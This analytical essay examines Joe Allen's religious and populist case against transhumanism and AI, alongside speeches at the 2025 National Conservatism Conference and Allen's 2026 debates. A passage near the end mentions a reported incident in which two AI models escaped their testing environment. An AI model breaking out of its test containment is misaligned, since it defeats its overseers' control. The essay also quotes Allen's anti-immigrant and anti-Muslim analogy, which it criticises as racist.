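# Joe Allen's critique of transhumanism and the 2025 National Conservatism Conference

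## Joe Allen and his part in the 2025 conference

Joe Allen is an American writer who argues that the people building the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) want to surpass or replace humanity, and that this ambition is a false religion a rich few are imposing on everyone else. He became known on War Room, the daily political show of Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. In September 2025, several speakers made a similar complaint and attacked transhumanism by name at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, whose programme included senior members of the Trump administration. As far as has been documented, Allen played a much smaller part in the conference than those speakers did.

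Allen worked as an arena rigger on rock, country, rap and classical tours, and on cage fights. He studied religion and science at the University of Tennessee and then at Boston University, where his master's degree focused on how cognitive science and human evolution relate to religion. He wrote for conservative outlets such as *The Federalist* and *Chronicles*, and in 2021 joined War Room, where he took the title "transhumanism editor". His book *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity* came out in 2023 with a foreword by Bannon.

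Allen has since left that post, though the exact date is uncertain. The notes to a June 2025 podcast, *Is Transhumanism Inevitable?* (Casey and Allen, 2025), list him as War Room's tech correspondent. *The MAGA Case Against AI Accelerationism* (Wright, 2025) still billed him with War Room that August. By September 2026 he was the programme's former transhumanism editor, according to Semafor's *AI loses a Dallas debate*. The conference met near the start of that interval, while Allen was still working for Bannon.

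Transhumanism usually means the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as disease, ageing, death and limited intelligence. In *Dark Aeon*, Allen broadens the word to cover a merger with machines that billions of smartphone users have already begun. A posthuman is a being so altered, or so different in origin, that it no longer counts as human, and some writers also use the word for machine successors. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks. Much of the rhetoric at the conference treated these ideas as one, though people can support one without supporting the others. Someone may want a cure for ageing but dread superintelligence, for example.

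### The conference

National conservatism puts nation, religion and family ahead of free markets and individual choice. Yoram Hazony, an Israeli-American philosopher, started the movement's conference in 2019 (Washington Examiner, *National conservatives gather in Washington to consolidate movement*, 2025), and the Edmund Burke Foundation runs it. NatCon 5, the fifth in the numbered series, met at a Washington hotel on 2–4 September 2025.

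The conference consists more of speeches and panels than rallies, and its ideas have reached government before. Emily Brooks gave an example in The Hill's *What to watch in the National Conservatism Conference that's shaken the right*. JD Vance, then a Senate candidate, called the universities the enemy in a 2021 NatCon speech, and speakers in 2024 talked about taxing their endowments. Trump later signed a bill that raised those taxes. Peter Thiel, one of the country's best-known technology investors, signed the movement's statement of principles, which accepts free enterprise but holds that the free market "cannot be absolute".

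The 2025 meeting was the first since Trump's return to office, and Hazony told the audience, "Our friends are in power." The speakers included Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, and Russell Vought, the White House budget director. Organisers counted 1,253 registrations, up from 1,058 at the previous conference in Washington and 688 in Orlando in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *NatCon 2025 boasts record-breaking registrations in first conference following Trump's second victory* (2025).

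Those friends disagreed about technology. Many attendees distrusted the tech right, the investors and executives in Trump's 2024 coalition who favour fast AI development. Nguyen reported in The Verge's *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* that nearly half the panels dealt explicitly with technology. Brad Littlejohn counted two breakout sessions on AI in WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*. The figures are compatible because Nguyen's includes technology panels about schools, the economy and national defence.

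### Allen at NatCon 5

No known text, recording or press report shows Allen giving a talk at NatCon 5. He did do a short interview for War Room with Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico who spoke at the conference. Miller counted the interview among the follow-ups that his talk had drawn from conservative media. Allen had also recently interviewed Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of human extinction from AI.

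When Miller wrote about AI at the conference, he named the other speakers he had in mind, and Allen was not among them. This proves little on its own, because Miller also left out Bannon, who certainly spoke. The press coverage is somewhat better evidence. Nguyen, Littlejohn and The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025) all covered the attacks on transhumanism, but none mentioned a speech by Allen, the one journalist with the word in his job title. This evidence suggests that Allen took part as an interviewer, so this report attributes the arguments that follow to the people who made them.

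### Bovard's opening speech

Rachel Bovard is vice president of programmes at the Conservative Partnership Institute, a Washington organisation, and sits on the board of the foundation behind NatCon. Her speech on the first day, which she adapted for print as The Federalist's *How To Stop MAGA From Getting Corrupted By Its Own Success* (2025), was mostly about coalitions. She argued that within months of conservatives winning the Cold War, Wall Street, the neoconservatives and corporate libertarians had taken control from the voters who had delivered the victories. She feared this would happen again, saying that Trump's majority was attracting allies whose goals were incompatible with its own and that AI was the most pressing of the coming disputes.

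Bovard thanked the tech right for its help in 2024. She then condemned transhumanism outright, defining it as the belief that technology can raise people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities beyond their present limits. She said the idea was as old as Genesis, where the serpent promises Eve that she will not die and will be like a god, and that it denied that every person bears the image of God. She concluded that "by definition, there is no such thing as a trans-human conservative."

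Bovard also predicted that people would use the new techniques to eliminate children with Down syndrome and eventually children with the wrong hair colour, and to euthanize the elderly to relieve families and health budgets. She offered no evidence that these outcomes must follow, and they do not follow from her definition, because a person can believe that technology can extend human capacities without supporting euthanasia, which requires no enhancement technology. *The Severe Downsides of 'Transhumanism' Paranoia*, a column in The American Conservative, makes the related complaint that the word covers both the longevity routines of rich eccentrics, which it considers bizarre and mostly harmless, and technological growth in general. It also notes that Bovard called transhumanism boring and an existential threat from hell at almost the same time.

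Bovard's position on AI itself was much milder. She wanted American AI research and the use of AI in health care and transport, with protections for civil liberties. She did not want to expel engineers from the coalition, but she wanted conservatives to treat the alliance as short-term and stay in charge of it. Hazony was more conciliatory in his opening address, warning against purges and telling the audience that coalitions succeed by honouring their partners.

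### Hawley and the common man

Josh Hawley, the Republican senator from Missouri, spoke on the last day, hours before Trump hosted two dozen technology leaders for dinner at the White House. Hawley opened with the epic of Gilgamesh, the Mesopotamian king who finds a plant that restores youth and loses it to a serpent. Gilgamesh goes home still mortal and, in Hawley's telling, still human. Hawley argued that the technology elite was on the same quest, and that this explained its fervour for AI, which money alone could not explain.

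Hawley then turned to Julian Huxley, the British biologist and eugenicist who wrote in 1957 that he believed in transhumanism. He focused on Huxley's line about the universe becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley took "a few of us" to mean the better sort of people, and argued that the billionaires who now spend fortunes on staying young think the same way. The quotation gives little support to this argument. It describes who has understood evolution so far, and Hawley himself added the claim that only those people would share in the benefits.

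Hawley's central argument was that America rests on the worth and liberty of the common man, that transhumanism rejects his worth, and that AI threatens his liberty. On worth, Hawley reasoned that transhumanists want to overcome common limits and weaknesses, so they want to replace "the common", and therefore common people. This argument confuses two meanings of "common". Death is common because everybody dies, while a farmer is a common man because he is not one of the elite. A person can want to abolish death without any contempt for common people. Hawley made a stronger argument about access. If treatments to overcome these limits cost billions, few people will get them, and he foresaw genetically modified people ruling over the rest as a caste.

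Hawley's argument about liberty was more concrete. He described twenty years of innovation as a one-way transfer of power, in which companies came to know almost everything about their users and to profit from it. He said AI would extend this transfer to work. He cited one chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years, and said that self-driving vehicles would put the country's 3.5 million truckers out of work "near instantly", though he gave no timetable or source for the trucking forecast. He also held that AI was serving transhumanist ends whatever its promoters believed, so his economic case would stand even if most engineers had never thought about immortality.

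Hawley then asked for law. Only humans should drive cars and trucks, he argued, and only humans should enter into contracts or advise on critical medical treatment, proposals that Adams (2025), in *Hawley Decries Transhumanism as Elitists' Contempt for Common People*, reported from the speech as he delivered it. Hawley also wanted:

- property rights in personal data, with a right to sue companies that use it, and full repeal of Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post;
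- government inspection of the most advanced AI systems, and a duty on large companies to report each time they replace a worker with a machine;
- technical standards to protect children from harmful chatbots, and serious thought about age checks;
- freedom for the states to pass AI laws of their own while Congress deliberates.

None of this would ban AI, or even superintelligence.

### Miller's false god

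Miller did want a ban. He gave a fifteen-minute talk, "Artificial Superintelligence would ruin everything", in a first-day session called "AI and the American Soul". He put the chance that superintelligence would wipe out humanity well above 50 per cent, and told the audience that people who know more about AI generally give higher estimates. He later narrowed that claim to people who know more about AI risk and safety. But he had found that talk of extinction leaves many people unmoved, so he spent most of his time on the industry's best case, in which humanity survives, and argued that superintelligence would still ruin education, work, marriage and religion.

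Miller worried about who would set the values of an all-knowing tutor. He also thought young people who had tried artificial partners, attentive and available in any number, would lose interest in marrying human ones. His argument about work was the most careful. Economists tend to answer fears of automation by pointing to the new jobs that growth creates. Miller replied that machines able to learn any job faster than people can would take the new jobs too, and that families would then live on payments funded by AI companies for as long as the companies chose to continue them. His reply is sound if the machines are also cheaper than people at every task, but Miller made that part of his definition and did not try to show it.

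Miller's last argument was religious. He described AI developers as mostly secular people who put their faith in a coming superintelligence instead of God. Some of them jokingly call it the "sand-god", since silicon comes from sand. Miller said such a machine might seem to know everything and be everywhere, but it would be a false god because it could offer no love, mercy or salvation. He called for treaties and strict regulation to shut down its development worldwide, and for a campaign to stigmatize developers as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith".

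Miller denied that the United States and China were in an arms race, because neither would control the superintelligence that resulted. He compared them to two drivers racing towards a cliff, who can easily agree to stop if both see it. But a government that believes it can control a superintelligence still has a reason to race, and so does one that only suspects its rival of believing so.

Miller was an unusual person to make the religious part of the argument, since he had been an atheist for decades and now calls himself an agnostic. Some readers online later questioned his use of the language of faith. He opposes the replacement of people by machines, but not enhancement as such. He is content with embryo screening and with gradual genetic improvement over generations, which Bovard had just denounced as eugenics backed by venture capital. He and Bovard both attacked transhumanism that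 day but meant different things by it.

### Miller against Sankar

That afternoon, at another panel, "The Need for Heroism", Miller took the microphone from the floor and criticized Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, a data-analysis company with large government contracts. Sankar had just compared technology founders to the Founding Fathers. According to Nguyen, Miller told him that the AI industry had almost no ideological overlap with national conservatism. Miller said its people were globalist, secular, liberal transhumanists who wanted mass unemployment and regarded humanity as a "bootloader" for superintelligence, meaning a small program that starts a larger one and then has no further use.

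Sankar conceded that Silicon Valley's secular culture had filled a "God-shaped hole" with belief in artificial general intelligence, AI that matches human abilities in all areas. But he denied that the belief came with the technology. He said that the arrival of AI could not be reversed, but that this "doesn't imply a transhumanist future." AI could, he said, be a tool for enterprising Americans and a way to spread the country's values.

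Miller and Sankar agreed more about the industry's culture than their tone suggested, but they disagreed over whether anyone could have AI without the industry's ideology. Bovard's speech supported Sankar's view on that question. Miller also overstated his case on unemployment. The executives he cited in his talk predicted that jobs would vanish and proposed welfare payments in response, which is different from wanting the jobs to vanish. Sankar's answer still did not address Miller's main fear, because a company that builds superintelligence for patriotic reasons can lose control of it too.

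Nguyen judged that few people at the hotel shared Sankar's optimism. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, partly shared it. He spoke in the session on "Tech and the Future of the Family" and called the bright future he hoped for "fragile". On the same panel, Michael Toscano, who directs a technology programme for families, asked the administration to bring the industry and its social critics into formal negotiations. Elsewhere he suggested that conservatives learn from the labour unions.

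Bannon gave closing remarks. The Daily Signal mainly reported his demand to cut economic ties with China at once. He also said AI might have tremendous upsides, but compared the downside to a bottomless pit. He objected to the people in charge of it, Silicon Valley technologists whose loyalty to the United States he doubted. "I don't want them making decisions for the American people," he said, and the crowd applauded.

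## The religious argument against transhumanism

Bovard and Miller each spoke about religion for a few minutes at the conference. Allen had published a book on the subject, *Dark Aeon*, two years earlier. In it he defines transhumanism as "the great merger of humankind with the Machine". He writes that people now use smartphones and will later wire their brains to AI. He describes transhumanism as ultimately "a spiritual orientation" toward the machine that people have made rather than the God who made them. Academy of Ideas' *The Darkside of AI*, a video essay that draws heavily on the book, quotes the passage in full.

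Allen's religious argument requires the merger and the orientation to go together, but in several ordinary cases they don't. People can merge with machines through their bodies and habits without believing anything in particular, while the orientation concerns what they trust and hope for.

### Four cases

Allen called the smartphone "the first step" on The Federalist's radio programme in August 2023. He agreed with Elon Musk that people are already cyborgs because they keep so much of their personality and desires in a digital layer outside themselves. That is a fair description of how many people live, but the idea of a merger with technology does not distinguish a devout Christian who owns a phone from an engineer who hopes to upload his mind. By that standard, billions of phone users would be transhumanists, though most of them have never heard of transhumanism.

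A brain implant is a much more literal merger of human and machine. Allen explained on the same programme how Neuralink, Musk's implant company, got a monkey named Pager to play the video game Pong. Pager first learned with a joystick, rewarded with sips of banana smoothie, while two implants recorded which brain signals went with which movements. The researchers then unplugged the joystick so that the signals controlled the game, and finally took the joystick away. By then, another company, Blackrock Neurotech, had put electrodes in about fifty patients, some of whom could type with them. Allen grants the "obvious benefit" for people who cannot otherwise speak, but he worries that companies will move "from healing to enhancement", and he says that Musk and Tom Oxley of Synchron, a rival firm, have made this their stated goal. This is a good reason to watch the companies, but not to think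 that a paralysed man who wants to talk to his family has changed his religion.

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can test several embryos and choose one, which does not merge the child with a machine. Yet Allen clearly means to include genetic technology, since *Dark Aeon* describes transhumanists rewriting DNA, growing modified babies in artificial wombs and steering evolution as they please. In an interview that The Blaze wrote up, he gave a definition that fits embryo selection better, calling transhumanism the drive to use science and technology "to go beyond the human". Whether embryo selection does that depends on what the parents select for. Selecting for intelligence over many generations might go beyond the human, but avoiding a fatal disease does not.

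If machines replace people altogether, the two have not merged, because no people are left. Allen connects replacement and merger through fear. He writes that once superintelligent machines exist, people "will be forced" to merge with them to survive.

So the merger part of the definition seems to get things backwards, since it includes using a phone but leaves out machines that would succeed humans. The spiritual orientation is a better test because it distinguishes someone who longs for machines to inherit the earth from someone checking bus times. Allen relied on this part of the definition at First Baptist Church in Dallas in March 2026. CNN's Gold reported in *This anti-AI evangelist is growing more popular* that Allen told several hundred people he had no quarrel with modern technology, only with the perception of AI as a "god" that knows better than humans what is good and true.

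Someone who asks a chatbot how to live, and obeys, is treating it as an authority rather than as a tool for tasks like fixing a spreadsheet. Allen gave a good example of the danger in 2023. He said that a child taught by a chatbot from the earliest age would learn that the machine has most of the answers, and often the best ones, and would come to treat it as a mentor and trusted companion.

The line is harder to apply in practice. Allen also told the Dallas audience that AI "uses you", and if he is right, calling it a tool will not protect anyone. In 2023 he admitted that he had not answered the question of where to draw the line very well, in his book or in his life. He offered instead two sensible questions, neither of which depends on religious belief: who gets more out of the exchange, the user or the company, and what will the technology look like in the long term?

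### The argument in order

Put in order, the argument that runs through Allen's book, interviews and lectures goes roughly like this:

1. The leaders of AI development want to surpass or replace human beings.
2. Their hope works as a religion, with salvation, immortality and a godlike mind.
3. Nothing that people have made may take God's place.
4. People should therefore resist the project.

### What AI leaders want

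The "or" between "surpass" and "replace" joins two very different aims. AI leaders openly say they want to surpass human intelligence. The best-known evidence that they want to replace it is the phrase "biological bootloader", which Miller used against Sankar as though the whole industry had adopted it. People usually quote the phrase from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, though Musk has used the image too, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*.

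The bootloader line comes from Altman's December 2017 blog post *The Merge*. His "guess" was that people can either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution, or "figure out what a successful merge looks like". He preferred the merge, so quoting the bootloader line as his goal reverses the post's meaning. He reasoned that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so it would be better for everyone to be on one team. He called the merge "probably our best-case scenario".

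The post still supports Allen's argument. Altman wrote that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces would all happen unless people destroyed themselves first, and that the process "probably cannot be stopped". He also thought the merge had already begun, with phones directing what people do and social media feeds determining how they feel, which is almost exactly what Allen describes as the first stage.

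The two men disagree about whether anyone could refuse to join with superhuman AI. If nothing can stop such AI, joining with it may simply be prudent, and a person could recommend it without any religious motive. If people can stop it, Altman's forecast starts to look like a plan, because he runs one of the companies most likely to make it come true. Altman ended the post by asking for worldwide coordination, so he must have thought that some of the outcome was still undecided.

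It is also unclear how much of humanity would survive a successful merge. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues on secular grounds that even Altman's good case would mean the complete disappearance of our species. That may be true if the merge means redesigning our descendants. But Altman also allowed for a version in which people "just become really close friends with a chatbot", which would not end the species.

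Altman's later statements are milder. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he predicts that people will go on caring about one another and not very much about machines. More recently he wrote of building "tools to augment and elevate people" and not entities to replace them, which The Nation (2026) took as an attempt to calm people worried about their jobs. But he has also put money behind the older idea. In January 2026 he and OpenAI backed Merge Labs, a company with $252 million that hopes to link brains to computers, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*.

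All this is decent evidence that Altman wants to surpass human intelligence and favours a merge, but poor evidence that he wants people replaced. Musk's case is similar, since he has presented brain implants as a way for people to keep up with AI. Allen said in 2023 that whether Musk was cynical or sincere, he was "at the center of driving these dreams forward". Allen also writes of "good people constructing a digital abomination", a phrase that appears in the publisher's description on OverDrive, a library lending service. This is a reasonable answer, but it changes the premise from what the leaders want to where their work is heading.

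The American Conservative's columnist made a different argument against the premise, calling transhumanism "a fringe notion" that conservatives think is more important than it is. The column criticized Bovard and Hawley and did not mention Allen. The columnist argued that Trump's voters were angry about immigration, racial preferences and censorship, none of which transhumanists had caused. This is a plausible account of the voters, but it matters less to Allen's premise, which concerns a small number of very rich people.

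Chronicles' *MAGA's Transhumanist Tension* took the opposite view, that the tech right is speeding the country towards a new phase of human evolution and usually hides its contempt for other considerations. Its evidence included a meme with which the investor Marc Andreessen mocked the pope, but that shows little more than a dislike of moral lectures. Dean Ball is better evidence. He was the main staff drafter of the White House's AI Action Plan, as Mounk explains in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball expects an "accelerated fusion of man and machine" to be among the breakthroughs people will need to keep their grip on the world. Transhumanist ideas can therefore get a hearing in the White House even if few voters share them.

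### Whether the hope is a religion

Allen's evidence is mostly that transhumanist hopes take a religious form. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who helped popularize the word "singularity", predicted in 2005 that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that people and computers would essentially merge around 2045, as Fortune (2026) recalled. Allen is less interested in whether the dates are right than in how Kurzweil "lays out a mythos for our future". *Dark Aeon* describes a creed that is still forming and full of internal disputes: "Its mythos is science. Its ethos is calculation. Its salvific principle is technology." In Dallas, Allen said more briefly that the tech elite wants to replace God with the "religion of AI".

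Allen did not originate the comparison between transhumanism and religion, and other writers have made it too. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, describes a dream that technology will repair a broken world, save the body from death and free the mind from matter. An essay on the website of the Oxford Martin School calls transhumanist theories a secular outgrowth of Christian ideas about the end of time. It traces the word "transhuman" to an 1814 translation of Dante, where the poet's flesh changes as he rises into heaven. Epstein, in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, reports that Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, filed papers with the US tax authorities for a church devoted to "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence", though one church does not represent the whole industry.

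At Georgia Tech in early 2026, Allen pushed the religious argument much further by playing clips of Altman cut together with footage of Marshall Applewhite, who led the Heaven's Gate group. Thirty-nine of its members killed themselves in 1997, expecting to leave their bodies and join higher beings who were travelling with the Hale-Bopp comet. Allen told the students that this was a good metaphor for what AI leaders believe. The metaphor fits the hope of uploading minds, which also treats the body as a container to leave behind. It fits life extension badly, since people who want to live to 150 are trying to keep their bodies. The clips can show that the two men sound alike, but not that they believe the same things.

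Three transhumanists debated Allen online on 15 October 2023: Natasha Vita-More, who directed Humanity+; Max More, who wrote an early statement of transhumanist philosophy; and Nell Watson, who lectures on machine intelligence. Humanity+ replied to critics like Allen in *Philosophy* (2023), its notice of the event. It traced transhumanism to the Renaissance, the Enlightenment and the academic study of the future. It also said that technology is a tool, and that people need not worship a tool for it to be useful.

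This works against the claim that transhumanists must be worshippers, but less well against the claim that their hope functions as a religion, because people can build their lives around a hope without worshipping anything. But many things are religions in that loose sense, probably including nationalism and the campaign against AI, whose speakers travel to warn of the end of the world. Having such a hope isn't obviously wrong. To accuse transhumanists of idolatry, Allen needs a stricter sense of religion, in which people worship the machine or place their final trust in it, and the evidence for that covers only Levandowski and perhaps a few others. This seems to be the weakest point in Allen's argument.

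The two senses are hard to tell apart in More's later reasoning. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* describes a separate online discussion in which he stressed the risk of *not* using artificial general intelligence, since everyone now alive is dying of ageing and the technology might prevent it. Allen could read this as a promise of eternal life, but cancer researchers also want to stop people dying. More's hope would be a matter of faith only if he kept it after the evidence had turned against it.

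### A made thing in God's place

Allen spends little effort defending the theological premise, and he hardly needs to in front of a Baptist congregation. His objection has to be about who brings about transcendence rather than transcendence itself, since Christians also hope to go beyond the human through resurrection, and Dante's flesh changes on his way to God. This is why Allen contrasts a Creator with a machine that people created.

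The argument's premise also does not depend on how capable AI becomes. Allen told The Blaze that "god-like" AI was likely a "sales pitch", but that people would still treat the machines as "digital deities". An idol can do harm without having divine powers, so Allen can doubt the industry's promises and still fear that people will worship its machines.

After the Georgia Tech lecture, Allen compared data centres to the neurons that form in a growing foetus's brain, called them "neurons of the Antichrist", and spoke of a "false messiah". He offered this as a way to think about them, and it is unclear how literally he meant it. Taken literally, it adds a prophecy about current events to what had been a rule about worship, and the prophecy would need its own evidence. Many Christians criticise AI without making such a prophecy. According to The Christian Post's *NT Wright warns of AI dangers*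 (2026), the New Testament scholar N.T. Wright warned in late 2026 that AI threatens human flourishing and urged Christians not to surrender their God-given responsibility to it. In the same report, Wright, who was not responding to Allen, called speculation about the Antichrist a "very American" concern.

### From idolatry to resistance

Even if Allen is right so far, it doesn't follow that anyone should stop building AI. If the sin is worship, the obvious remedy is to stop worshipping. Littlejohn made a similar distinction in WORLD, writing that one may denounce a business model or an ideology without denouncing a technology. Allen needs a further reason to resist the technology itself. One candidate is his point that children will place this kind of trust in a machine that teaches and befriends them all day, whatever its makers intend.

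Miller objects for a different reason. He thinks replacing humanity is wrong in itself. He accepts regenerative medicine and gradual genetic improvement, but he rejects replacing people with superintelligent machines so that intelligence can spread across the galaxy faster, and he thinks transhumanism becomes dangerous when it turns into contempt for people as they are. His view allows phones, medical implants and embryo testing but not a successor to humanity, which is a much clearer distinction than Allen's definition gives. However, enough modest steps could also produce beings whom nobody would recognise as human. Miller can reply that slow change gives each generation time to reconsider, but then he is objecting partly to the speed of the change.

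Ball worries about how this kind of argument affects politics. The day after the conference, he told Nguyen that the right could have a very reasonable discussion about making chatbots safer for children, but he doubted it would be fruitful with people whose real objective was "a sort of religious war against technology and technologists". He was talking about the movement at NatCon and did not mention Allen.

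Hawley is a partial counterexample, since the speech in which he attacked transhumanism also included a list of fairly ordinary laws. But Ball has a point about the more heated language, because people who see their opponents as the Antichrist are unlikely to negotiate safety standards with them. Allen has not always used such language. In 2023 he said that every technology he had written about had some kind of upside and that no single answer would suit them all, and Ball could work with someone who holds that view. Ball objects that the religious argument damages policy debate, which does not refute its claim that AI leaders are building a false god.

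### For readers without religious belief

If there is no God, the charge of idolatry fails, and so does any blanket suspicion of enhancement. But several of Allen's worries depend on neither. People have good secular reasons not to let a machine decide what is good and true, especially one that nobody can check. Altman conceded in his 2017 post that no single person still understood the algorithms that run people's feeds and searches. Allen also fears that children who depend on machines for their thinking will never learn the skills that have kept civilisation going, and that the machines will then fail. Psychologists and teachers could test at least the first of these fears.

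Allen also argues from the risk of replacement. He describes himself as "more agnostic than true believer" about whether transhumanist dreams will come true, since inventors make many empty promises. He thinks people should resist anyway, because even if a thousand attempts fail, only the one that succeeds will matter. This argument is about as strong for an atheist as for a believer. It gives no reason to worry about smartphones, whose success would not be a catastrophe.

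More could also reverse this argument by saying that a thousand attempts to cure ageing may fail, but the one that succeeds would save more lives than any medicine in history. It counts in Allen's favour, though, that a mistaken delay would be easier to undo. If people delay the technology, many who are now alive will die of old age, which is a terrible loss, but their descendants can still decide to build it, whereas nobody will be left to reconsider if machines replace humanity.

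## The populist argument about who decides

Allen also makes an argument that doesn't depend on God or human extinction. He says a few billionaires are making decisions that change how everyone else works, learns and gets along with other people, without asking them. The public is therefore entitled to refuse, in his view, and government should step in on its behalf. Semafor reported that at a debate in Dallas in September 2026, Allen said people like him "are subject to the decisions made by billionaires, and we were not consulted". He added that when they revolt, they are told they are "reactionary rubes".

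This argument is easier to defend than the one in Hawley's speech about the common man, because Allen doesn't have to show that technology leaders despise ordinary people. A billionaire who cares about them might still owe them a say before changing their lives.

An obvious objection is that nobody consulted the public about the printing press or television either. Allen has criticized both, telling The Federalist in 2023 that the printing press had brought wars and upheaval and that television really had made children dumber. But he presumably doesn't want a vote on every invention. A more modest version of the argument would distinguish between technologies people can decline and those other people choose for them. Anyone can delete a chatbot from a phone, but a pupil whose school has bought an AI tutor has much less choice, as does a clerk whose employer has installed software to monitor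 her work.

Allen's best addition is to ask what happens to people who refuse a technology. In a 2023 interview with the podcast Hearts of Oak, he asked how someone who rejects digital currency will buy things once everyone else uses it, and how someone who rejects AI will compete with people who use it. Refusing may bring no disadvantage at first but a serious one later, even if no one is ever forced to adopt the technology.

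He also gave an example of a technology that works well but still takes power away from people. He accepted that self-driving cars have fewer accidents than human drivers. But if trucks drove themselves, he said, truckers could no longer protest by convoy, because whoever ran the system could switch the trucks off.

A weaker argument in the same interview was that companies and governments create people's desires, so users only think they are in control. If that is true, it discredits votes as much as purchases, and nobody could tell whether the public had really refused.

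### The conversation with Robert Wright

On 13 August 2025, three weeks before the conference, Allen recorded an hour-long conversation with the journalist Robert Wright, published as *The MAGA Case Against AI Accelerationism*. According to Wright's outline, they spent about thirteen minutes on how the pandemic had turned Trump's supporters against technology, more than they spent on Palantir and China combined. They also discussed the conservative case for regulating AI.

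The pandemic wiped out Allen's concert work, which then came back with masks and vaccine mandates. He told Hearts of Oak that almost no Americans wore masks until 2020, as an example of how suddenly people can accept something new. He also thought the experience had given people practice in "when to say no and how to say no", which they would need because more impositions were coming. It is an odd precedent for his present position, though, because governments imposed many of the pandemic rules, and he now wants government to help.

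Wright's outline calls Palantir a "bipartisan bête noire", and Allen is suspicious of surveillance by his own side too. In 2023 he predicted that if the right returned to power, it would punish its enemies with the same methods he feared the left would use, such as cutting them off from their banks.

### The debate with Joe Lonsdale

Allen put some of these arguments to Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist and co-founder of Palantir, in a debate on 9 September 2026 at Forum, an event for the new American right. Allen pressed Lonsdale about Palantir's surveillance technology, and Lonsdale replied that he was "obsessed with civil liberties", according to Gizmodo's *The Far-Right Pivots to Hating ‘Algorithmic Immigrants’*.

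Allen said that technology was leaving children "deranged" and making relationships more "synthetic". He also said that technology companies were taking over education, first through classroom software and now through AI tutors and even AI teachers. For people who live near data centres, he said, the buildings are "a constant humming reminder of a future they don't believe in". The claim about children's minds needs evidence of harm, and neither Semafor nor Gizmodo reports that he offered any. His complaint about schools doesn't depend on such evidence, because a parent can object to a company taking over the teaching even if test scores go up.

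Lonsdale's main reply was that AI belongs to an American tradition of growth through new technology. "We have Kitty Hawk, we have 747s, we built the railroads," he said. This is a serious point, since railways and aircraft enriched many people who had never asked for them. But it addresses whether AI will be good for the country, and Allen was asking who gets to decide. The railways are also an awkward example, because Congress began regulating them in 1887 after farmers complained about their rates.

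He also blamed "psyops from China" for the complaints about AI and compared them to "Black Lives Matter hysteria". Allen noted that the claim about China rested partly on a report on X that cited 200 little-seen accounts. The claim has some support, since OpenAI has described a cluster of accounts originating in China that spread messages against data centres, as *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* recounts. But this does not show that the accounts changed many minds. Gizmodo cites a Gallup poll in which more Americans would accept a nuclear power plant in their community than an AI data centre, a result that propaganda alone seems unlikely to explain. Allen replied that fear of surveillance is much older, and he pointed to *The Conversation*, Francis Ford Coppola's 1974 film about wiretapping.

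### "Algorithmic immigrants"

Allen used the phrase "algorithmic immigrants" five times that night, by Gizmodo's count. He said that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were using data centres to train replacements for American workers. He called this "the greater replacement", a play on the "great replacement", the conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations with immigrants. When Lonsdale asked what he had against data centres, Allen asked why anyone would object to a mosque in the neighbourhood. He answered that the people inside "aren't like me" and want a different future, then turned straight to the data centre.

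He had been developing this argument since at least 2023, when he told Hearts of Oak that technology was changing the country much as immigration had, with too few people noticing until it was too late.

Allen borrows a story that a hard-right audience already knows, in which employers want cheap labour, politicians let it in, residents get no say, and respectable people call anyone who objects a bigot. With AI in the immigrants' place, listeners know at once whom to blame. The comparison probably also helps Allen with conservatives who dislike regulation, since many of them already want the state to act forcefully on immigration.

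The comparison relies on hostility towards Muslims and immigrants, and Gizmodo called Allen's examples "extremely racist". It is unfair to the people in it, because someone who worships at a mosque is a neighbour with rights, whereas nobody wrongs a data centre by refusing to have one nearby.

The comparison with immigration also describes software poorly. The companies Allen named are American, so closing the border would not keep them out. A town that turns away a data centre will still get the software over the internet, and copies of one program can work in thousands of places at once. An immigrant also earns wages and spends much of them locally, while the wages that software saves go to its owners and the firms that use it. The comparison obscures this last difference, which strengthens Allen's economic complaint.

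The comparison also blames the wrong party. Allen said the immigrants were "out of control" and had already broken out and invaded other companies, and he mentioned Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He may have been referring to OpenAI's statement that two of its models had escaped their testing environment, an incident described in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*. An immigrant answers for his own conduct, but no court can jail a model, so the company that built and tested it has to answer for what it does.

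Allen made a version of this point himself. If humans working for a corporation whispered to a child to kill himself, he said, "they would be charged, right?" He thought talking about AI as if it were human could be useful if it led to accountability. But that requires people to look for the company responsible, and calling the software an immigrant encourages them to focus on the software instead.

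### Asking the state for help

Allen said in Dallas that the only solution was for "big daddy gummint" to intervene. The joking phrase suggests he knew how strange this sounded. Three years earlier, he had told The Federalist that if American freedom survived, consumers would settle most of the ethical questions by choosing whether to adopt technologies. He also warned in *Dark Aeon* that fear of deadly AI could become an excuse to restrict freedom and build technocratic rule, in which experts and their systems govern everyone else.

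His argument about what people lose by refusing could explain why he no longer leaves the matter to consumers. If refusing gets harder each time someone else accepts, people deciding individually may all end up with something most of them didn't want, and only a common rule would prevent it.

The warning in *Dark Aeon* is harder to reconcile with his call for intervention, though how hard depends on which laws he means. A law that made companies liable for what their chatbots tell children would give officials little new power over citizens. Age checks, which Hawley wanted conservatives to consider, could require people to identify themselves online, and Allen has been warning about digital identity systems since at least 2023. The worldwide ban on superintelligence that Miller wants would probably require governments to track who owns large numbers of advanced chips. Allen can consistently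 ask the state to restrain companies as long as it doesn't do so by watching everybody.

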